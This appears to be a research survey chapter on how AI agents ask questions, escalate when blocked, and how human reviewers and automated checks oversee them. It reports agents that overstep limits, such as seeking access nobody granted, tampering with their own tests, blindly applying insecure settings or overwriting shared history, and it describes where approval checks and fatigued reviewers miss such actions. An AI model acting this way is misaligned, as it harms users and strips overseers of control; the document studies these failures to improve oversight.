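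Newer models did somewhat better. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and resolved 55% of the gaps in them, up from 27%. Claude Opus 4.7 improved less, from 9% to 15% on software, and stayed at 39% on databases. The simulated colleague recognised only 91% of relevant questions in a sample that people had labelled, so agents occasionally asked the right question and got no answer.

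### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found.

This reward sets an escalation threshold. In a task with four gaps, a question that uncovers a new gap earns 0.55 (0.3 plus 0.25), while a wasted question reduces the reward by 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a gap. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty for wasted questions.

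After training, the model found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it could not resolve, not just habits that suit databases or code.

The transfer between the two kinds of task is good evidence for that, but both used the same tool, the same simulated colleague and the same rules for planting gaps, so the model may have partly learned to recognize this benchmark's gaps. The tests also included only 30 tasks of each kind that the model had not seen in training, so one task changes the success rate by 3.3 percentage points.

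### How often newer models ask

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 74 tasks in a web browser. In just over half the tasks, the agent had to find and compare information on live websites. In the others, it had to act on copies of real sites, for example by booking a stay or sending a job offer. A language model played 44 users, including retired people and students, who put the request in their own words and often left something out. The agent could ask up to five questions.

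The table gives the share of runs with these simulated users in which the agent asked a question. The last two columns also include runs that used the task's original wording.

| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Total questions | Aimed at something the user had omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
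| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |

The agents asked more often before acting than before answering, which makes sense because a wrong booking does more harm than a wrong list of hotels. But users left out more on the information tasks, where most models almost never asked. Of all 609 questions, 24% were about something the user had omitted, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Much of the asking was confirmation that the user had requested. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of runs in which the user wanted to review the work first, but in only 16% of those in which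 the user told them to go ahead.

Forcing an agent to ask did not help. Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra with a rule that it must ask the user at least one question before acting. With the simulated users, it met 42.1% of the requirements, versus 43.4% without the rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, the score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%.

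The simulated users' answers were partly responsible. In 78% of them, the users added details that were not in the task, and in 9% they contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year a trip was for, and four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. The site had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. A real traveller would know the year. The experiment shows that compulsory questions can do harm when the answers are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about their effect with real customers.

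Better questions would also not have prevented most of the failures. Li and colleagues examined 1,230 runs that scored lower with a simulated user than with the original wording. In 59.9% of these, the user had stated the requirement and the agent had worked on it but got it wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on things the user never mentioned.

#### When the user doesn't know either

Asking the user doesn't help when the user doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose checkout page keeps timing out and who tells an agent to add payment retries. The request logs show that most of the payments that timed out had gone through and only the reply was lost. If the agent builds the feature as described, the shop will charge customers twice. The user doesn't know that the payments went through, so the agent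 has to find this out from the logs.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening instruction left out a requirement that later proved necessary. That figure gives some idea of how common gaps are in real work, which a benchmark with planted gaps can't do. The project itself contained enough information for an agent to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, so an agent that asked about every omission would ask many questions it could have answered by looking there.

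The researchers then built 64 tasks of this kind. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with a partial instruction than with a complete one. In the shop, an agent should check the order history first and ask the customer which mug she means only if both are still possible.

### When the way is blocked

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested what agents do when they cannot finish a task without outside help. For their benchmark, ImpasseBench, they took 102 bug-fixing tasks from ten Python projects and broke the computing environment in twelve ways, one at a time. Eight models made 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

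The right response depends on the fault:

- Six faults are persistent barriers, such as a source folder that the agent may read but not change. The agent should ask for help.
- Three prevent testing. The agent can still write the fix and report that it is untested.
- Two clear up after one or two failed calls, so the agent should try again.
- In the last, the reported bug isn't there, and the agent should check and then report that.

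An agent that escalated at the first error would fail the tasks where retrying works, and one that never escalated would get no help with persistent barriers.

For faults that do not clear by themselves, the researchers also defined the evidence an agent needs before it can fairly conclude what is wrong. In one run, the system blocked an edit, a listing showed that the folder belonged to the administrator, and the system blocked a change of permissions. The agent had enough evidence by step 5. A lost connection takes longer to judge because the temporary version of the fault produces the same error twice and then clears, so the agent must see three failures in a row.

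Agents facing a persistent barrier gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, on average by about step 7 or 8. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, although they could have stopped by using the ordinary tool for finishing a task, which let them state that they had not verified the work and explain why.

#### What an escalation tool changed

Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs with an extra tool that ended the run and sent a person a ticket, which is a written request for help. They told the agents to use it for persistent problems they could not fix themselves. The table covers only the six persistent barriers.

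| After sufficient evidence | Without the tool | With the tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs ended by the agent within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

In the unsafe requests, agents either tried to obtain access that nobody had given them or interfered with the tests that were supposed to judge their work. Chen and colleagues counted these requests even if the system refused them. PocketOS's agent similarly went looking for another token when its login failed.

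Every unsafe request that the researchers detected under a persistent barrier came after the agent had sufficient evidence, but so did most calls overall, and an agent has little reason to look for a way around a barrier before running into it. The drop from 3.89% to 0.68% of runs (from about 166 to 29 out of 4,271) is more informative. It suggests that agents made many of these attempts because they had no obvious alternative.

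The experiment introduced the tool and the instruction together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A sentence telling the agents that they may stop might have produced most of the effect on its own. A company that adds a hand-over tool without explaining when to use it may get a smaller benefit.

#### Models that ignore the tool or use it too soon

The results varied widely between models. With the tool, the share of runs that used up the budget fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and by 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two versions of the same OpenAI model, never used up their budgets even without the tool. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi and Haiku still used up theirs in between 12% and 26% of runs with the tool. Gemini 3.5 Flash also accounted for 24 of the 29 runs that still contained an unsafe request.

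Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool to send a ticket in only 19.7% of runs with a persistent barrier. It usually gave up quickly and marked the work as complete but unverified, which was honest, but it didn't ask anyone to restore access.

Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness for this model. It used fixed rules to recognise patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, then reminded the agent to review what work was still possible and offered a partly completed ticket. The researchers tested the monitor on 102 tasks they had not used to design it. This time, a successful escalation removed the barrier and let the agent continue.

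With the monitor, the share of blocked runs with an accepted escalation rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a working repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without a fault hardly changed, going from 50.3% to 49.0%. More than half the blocked runs still had no accepted escalation, so a company that needs a guarantee would have to let the harness stop the run instead of relying on the agent to do so.

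Some agents handed over too early. In ten runs, the agent filed a ticket and made no repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success on faults that clear on retry fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Handing over early did little harm in this experiment, where most of the faults needed outside help or prevented testing. In ordinary work, temporary faults may be much more common than persistent ones, and the same tendency would then produce many unnecessary tickets.

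### What the person receives

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra assess whether each of 3,149 tickets contained enough information for the recipient to act on it, without telling it which model had written the ticket. It judged that 74.1% did, and that recipients of the other 25.9% would have to ask for clarification.

In nearly all the tickets, the agent named the obstacle and the help it needed. But in 35.7% of them, it did not fully explain what it had already changed, what remained to be done and whether it had tested anything. This omission accounted for almost all of the inadequate tickets.

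The same omission would be serious in the refund shop. Suppose the agent sends a supervisor a ticket that reads "Account has four refunds in 90 days, please decide". That is the right reason to escalate, but the ticket doesn't mention that the agent had already issued a $140 store credit before checking the account history. Unaware of the credit, the supervisor approves the claim and pays another $140.

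Models that often escalated did not necessarily write good tickets. Kimi K2.5 sent a ticket in 82.0% of its runs with a persistent barrier, but only 52.7% of those tickets contained enough information. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely sent one, but 86.9% of its tickets were adequate. This may be fairly simple to fix with a form that requires the agent to list its changes and tests before it submits.

The ratings have two weaknesses. Terra was given only the task and the ticket, so it could judge whether a ticket was complete but not whether it was true. It also gave its highest rating, 92.1%, to its own tickets. These may have been the best, but a model can favour its own style even when the author's name is hidden. A better test would give the tickets to engineers and measure how long they take to resume the work.

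### Earlier evidence of blind goal pursuit

In an earlier study, *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that operated a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agents tended to pursue a goal regardless of whether it was safe, feasible or sensible, which the researchers called blind goal-directedness.

The 90 tasks came in three groups of 30. In one group, a harmless instruction led to harmful content, such as a request to copy a text file into a comment when the file contained a threat. In another, the instruction was ambiguous. For example, a user asked the agent to run the script that tidied a folder, but the folder held two scripts and one deleted everything. In the third, the instruction was contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

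On average, the models showed an intention to go ahead blindly in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 showed this intention least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%. Two small models completed relatively few of the bad actions, mainly because they weren't capable enough.

The researchers refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often agents behave this way in normal use. One of the nine models, o4-mini, also judged the results, including its own. It agreed with human judges in 93.75% of cases in a sample of 48 runs, but all 48 came from GPT-4.1.

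The agents' written reasoning is perhaps more useful than the averages. Some agents worked out where to click without ever considering whether they should. o4-mini noted that a requested permission setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, but then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that the huge partition was unsafe and unrealistic, but continued because the user had asked for it. Both models carried on after noticing a problem, much as Claude Opus 4.6 later submitted answers to database tasks it had described as impossible.

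When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to pause before each step and reconsider whether to proceed, Claude Opus 4's rate of blind intentions fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 84.4% to 44.4%. Most other models improved less.

All nine models are now old. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) expanded this testing to 300 tasks with harmless-looking instructions and included Claude Opus 4.5, which also predates the current generation. The ImpasseBench runs are the closest recent evidence, although they cover software repair rather than desktop work.

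### Does training for completion cause persistence?

Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence they observed to training. Developers commonly train coding agents with reinforcement learning that rewards code changes that pass the tests. This favours persistence, just as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers favours guessing. If extra steps carry no penalty, even a 1% chance of getting past a barrier has a higher expected reward than stopping, which earns nothing. If every training task is solvable, the agent also never encounters a task where it should stop.

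Some other evidence fits this explanation. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Trinh and colleagues' training experiment shows that rewards can make a model ask more effectively, so other rewards could plausibly make it ask less.

Automatic scoring can also penalise an agent for stopping correctly. Li and colleagues found 138 runs in which the user asked for a draft or a chance to review, the agent stopped as requested, and the automatic checker marked the task as failed. These runs made up 40% of the action runs that lost points. A developer who used such a checker as a training reward would be teaching agents to ignore such requests.

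But none of these studies varied the amount of completion training and measured the effect on persistence. The training experiment shows that rewarding a model for asking can improve how well it asks, but it doesn't show why the model asked so poorly to begin with.

The differences between models are also hard to explain by completion training alone. Developers built all of them to complete tasks, yet GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra stopped within about a dozen calls of having sufficient evidence, while Kimi K2.5 often used up its budget. Qwen3-Coder 30B stopped early and declared the work complete but unverified. If completion training can explain both why some models press on and why others finish too readily, it predicts very little about how a given model will behave.

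With the escalation tool, budget exhaustion fell to a fifth of its earlier level without any retraining, so most of the models were able to stop. They may have continued because they were told to finish a task and given little guidance on when to give up. Overconfidence could also contribute. The researchers judged at which step the evidence was sufficient, and an agent at that step may still expect its next attempt to work.

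To test the explanation, a developer could train two copies of one base model on the same tasks for the same length of time. One copy would earn points only for passing tests, while the other would also earn them for a justified handover when a task was blocked. The developer would then test both copies and the original model on kinds of barrier that did not appear in training.

If completion training causes persistence, the copy rewarded only for passing tests should make more calls after sufficient evidence than the original does, and the number should grow as training continues. The copy rewarded for handovers should make fewer, without giving up on faults that clear after a retry. The developer would also need to compare runs in which the copies were equally good at fixing bugs, because a more capable agent has more things to try.

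The developer could help separate persistence from overconfidence by pausing the run when there is enough evidence that the agent is blocked and asking it to estimate its chance of finishing without help. An agent that answers 60% and continues has misjudged the barrier, while one that answers 2% and then makes another 39 calls has recognized the barrier but failed to act on that judgment.

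## Do reviewers catch the errors that reach them?

When an agent asks for permission, a reviewer, either a person or a second model, has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. In an experiment with over a thousand people, human reviewers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while an automated check stopped nearly nine in ten. But in an independent test on ambiguous tasks, an earlier version of the same check missed four in five overreaching actions.

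### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human reviewers with the model that screens commands in the program's automatic mode. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

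The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed six that the testers stopped. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
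| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These reviewers would have added very little to the check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If the reviewers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, probably because some commands looked harmless to both.

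Giving a person the final say could make things worse. If the testers had been able to overrule the check and had made the same decisions, they would have let through 800 of the 937 commands it stopped. The experiment didn't test that arrangement, and people who know that a check has blocked a command would probably look harder, so they should let fewer through.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but the two figures describe different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

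Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and it published no false-alarm rate from the experiment. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The experiment planted one dangerous command, so the result estimates how often people miss such a command when it appears, not how often one appears in normal work.

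People can do much better when they expect threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. They made 409,000 decisions and caught about two threats in three. Kelly, in *AI Agent Permissions*, a blog post from a company that sells approval software, notes that about 34% of the commands were threats and that the players knew it was a test. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands and 35.0% of the attempts to access credentials and similar material outside the agent's task.

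The game and the experiment used different commands and different people, so the gap has several possible causes. But it suggests that the testers approved many commands they could have recognised as dangerous if they had been looking for danger. According to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, fatigue was also measurable in the game, within a single 60-second session.

A low catch rate changes which reviews are worth paying for. Suppose the refund agent is 90% likely to be right about the $140 coffee machine, so paying the claim has an expected loss of $14. A reviewer who stopped every wrong payment would save an average of $14, which is more than the $5 a review costs. A reviewer who stopped 13.6% of them would save only $1.90. But if an agent is right about 99% of database deletions and a wrong deletion costs $100,000, that same reviewer would save an average of $136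 per deletion.

### Commands, plans and what a prompt shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were harmful.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But this 39% is not a rate of catching harmful actions either, because users may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design.

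Plans also give the user more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agent products ask for approval. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the common formats. Previews of edited files and summaries of plans are the most informative, but products rarely attach them to requests to run a command.

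*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but it shows the user only the script's name, not what the script will do to their files. To find out, even an alert user would have to read the script, which few people will do dozens of times a day.

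*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers can inspect finished code at any time before using it, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

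Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. Wu and colleagues can't establish why. Developers who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers recruited online, so the 61% figure may not hold for developers in general.

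### Automation bias and approval fatigue

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: as a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is least prepared to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents, arguing that overseeing an agent wears down the skills that oversight requires.

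Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect the first prompt of the day, whereas approval fatigue builds up over many prompts. Anthropic's results fit both, since catch rates were low early in a session and even lower later. However, the early misses could also have occurred because testers didn't care about the code.

The remedies also differ. Breaks and shorter shifts should reduce fatigue but may not help a rested supervisor who trusts the agent too much. For excessive trust, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. In the refund shop, the supervisor would look at the photo and account history, choose "pay" or "refuse", and only then read the agent's note recommending payment. This takes longer than clicking yes, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence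 that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

A supervisor who has spent a year approving an agent's decisions may no longer be good at spotting a suspicious claim, and a newly hired one may never learn. One proposed remedy is for reviewers to regularly do the underlying work without AI.

They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A shop can learn little about an individual reviewer from one such test. If it planted one bad claim a day for 20 working days and its supervisor caught 15, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 53% to 89%. People's performance in the browser game suggests that frequent planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. If so, the measured rate would overstate how many errors reviewers would catch after the shop stopped planting them. Mitchell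 and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff.

Fatigue could also affect future models. Mitchell and colleagues worry that developers will train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve any action that comes with a confident summary, training would favour confident summaries over correct actions. They describe this as a risk and report no case of it.

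One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to follow and authorise a series of actions as they happen. Their paper argues from other people's research, much of it on older kinds of automation, so it can't show whether reviewers of agents get better or worse over time, or how quickly.

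#### Reviewers of agents' code over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how reviewers change with experience. It studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public projects during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, averaging 1.01 per review in their earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in their latest tenth.

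Reviewers becoming more lenient in general doesn't explain the shift, because the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' code changes did not get smaller over that period either.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust. They reason that a reviewer with good grounds for trusting an agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. Instead, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. However, reviewers write comments largely to point out problems, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers paid just as much attention. The developers updated the agents during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The median time between submission and review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5,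 but this includes waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

To separate the two explanations, someone would have to count the faults left in code that reviewers approved early and in code they approved late. If the agents had improved, the share of approved changes with faults should have fallen.

### When more reviews catch fewer errors

If each review makes the next one less careful, sending more cases to a person could reduce the number of errors that person catches. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which a person ought to approve or block. A program gives each action a risk score and escalates those at or above a threshold. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review number *ℓ* is

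*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews that the person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% by the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
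|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For each of these reviewers, escalating about two-thirds to three-quarters of the actions was safer than escalating all of them. If the program escalates too few, it lets dangerous actions through without review, but if it escalates too many, the harmless ones take up attention that reviewers need for the dangerous ones.

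Turan says this is a modelling result, not an observation of people. It follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that catch rates fall as prompts accumulate, but its testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%, which is far from the model's fall from 100% to 20%.

The benefit also depends on how well the software chooses which cases to escalate. Suppose the refund agent proposes 100 payments, 20 of them wrong, and a supervisor catches 80% of the errors in her first 25 reviews and 20% after that. If she reviews all 100 and the errors are evenly spread, she catches four of the five wrong payments in the first 25 and three of the other 15, for a total of seven. If the software sends her only 25 payments, including 15 of the wrong ones, she catches 12. If it picks the 25 at random, she catches four of the five wrong payments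 she sees, fewer than if she reviewed everything.

A company whose risk scores can't separate good actions from bad ones therefore saves only reviewers' time by escalating less. To test this on people, it could randomly assign some reviewers to see every case and others to see only the riskiest, then compare the share of all harmful actions each group stopped, counting those no reviewer saw as missed.

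### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users often stop reviewing actions one at a time. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

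Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change may be users adjusting the settings to their taste, as Anthropic acknowledges in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who disliked the agent may also have left before their 750th session.

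The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users still pay some attention, but it does not show that they catch harmful actions. According to The Decoder, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

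Interrupting also works only if the user can react before the harm is done. A programmer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can interrupt it, but interrupting could not have saved PocketOS's database.

People also appear to supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision is harder. On Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of tool calls for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, involved some form of human oversight. For complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, the figure was 67%.

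### How often the automated check is wrong

A model doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment the check's results stayed level regardless of session length. But the check makes its own errors, which Anthropic measured before releasing the automatic mode. It works in two stages. First, a quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no verdict on each action it receives. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again and reasons before deciding.

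| Actions tested | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to overeager agents and also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

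The second stage makes the check tolerable to use by blocking far fewer harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and attempts ten overreaching ones. The quick filter alone would stop about nine of the overreaching actions and 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about eight overreaching actions and 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would still be mistakes, but most would cause little disruption because the agent receives the refusal and tries another way without involving a person.

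#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in ordinary use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. An action that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Harm at that level includes deleting records from a live database.

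Those percentages depend on which sessions the software flagged. For example, 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 automatic ones might each include 63 that were seriously harmful. If the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for automatic mode, although automatic mode was no safer. Anthropic gives the percentages but not how often the software flagged sessions in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

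Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised against relying on the automatic check for high-stakes infrastructure, so people who followed that advice would have done their most dangerous work with manual approval. This alone could raise the harm in manual sessions. A fair comparison would assign users to a mode at random and count serious harm across all sessions.

### Mistaking a related permission for consent

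In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the agent's next action as dangerous, such as deleting something or overwriting shared history, but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the change's history on the shared server. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the check treated that one approval as covering the new action. In the refund shop, this would happen if a supervisor approved one exception for a loyal customer and the check then allowed the agent to make the same exception for that customer's next three claims.

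Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. People usually ask for things in loose terms, so a stricter reading of consent would presumably also block actions that users had asked for.

Anthropic gives the check only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the results of those calls, and it withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the check into a bad decision. The check did worse on the overreaching actions when it was given both the results and the explanations. But without the results, if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

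A person should have an advantage here, because users know what they meant. Anthropic's experiment did little to test this, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous in themselves and the testers were working on a task that someone else had set. A developer asked to approve the deletion of her own branches may be much better at noticing that she meant only the old ones, provided she reads the prompt.

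Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Because its testers stopped so few commands, this advice will probably help only if the reviews are rare enough to get the user's full attention.

### An independent test on ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts to test the check on requests that leave the agent's authority to act unclear. The prompts made the user's aim plain but not the exact target, the extent of the action or its risk. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tasks were clearing out old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting leftover files. The agent made 253 changes, and the check failed to stop 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

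Machine Heart gives the overall counts, and the percentages that Ji and colleagues report make it possible to break those counts down by whether the check examined the action.

| | Overreaching, stopped | Overreaching, missed | Authorised, stopped | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check examined it | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Edit inside the project, not examined | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from coverage. The check doesn't examine edits inside the user's project, and Ji and colleagues counted the overreaching ones as misses. This is reasonable for measuring the whole system, but those misses aren't evidence about the model's judgement. Leaving those edits out reduces the miss rate only to 70.3%.

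Most of the remaining difference comes from the tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to an employee or a later reviewer. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together, so the check had to determine which of them a vague request covered. They see no contradiction between the two results because the workloads were different.

Of the actions it examined on these tasks, the check blocked 30% of the overreaching ones and 32% of the authorised ones, about what blocking at random would achieve. Its false-alarm rate, measured over all authorised actions, rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones. The check seems to have responded more to how serious an action looked than to whether the user had permitted it, which fits Anthropic's own account of the check's misses.

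A version of Claude Opus judged which actions overreached, and people verified its judgements, but reviewers disagree about ambiguous requests. Turan had a model label his 125 actions as three different reviewers, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe while the cautious one called 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but a stricter or looser standard would probably change the 81% too. The test also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the check more information, such as whether a destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

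Neither miss rate is representative of ordinary use. More than half the actions in the stress test were overreaching, which would be very unusual in normal work. If a fifth of a company's overreaching actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be about 30%. No published figures show the real mix.

Ji and colleagues compared the check with correct answers, not with human reviewers, so their results don't show that human approval would have been safer. For such requests, though, asking the user which branches to delete is better than relying on either kind of reviewer.

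### Judging the effects of a command

Sometimes the user has authorised the exact command that the agent proposes, but the command causes harm that its text doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases that Claude Code's automatic mode allowed. In one, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a command to update a database also removed three of its tables. A person reading the same prompts would have had little reason to object.

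Better instructions can improve a reviewing model, as the bug-finding prompts did for code patches, but they can't supply facts that the command leaves out. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update that the user wanted.

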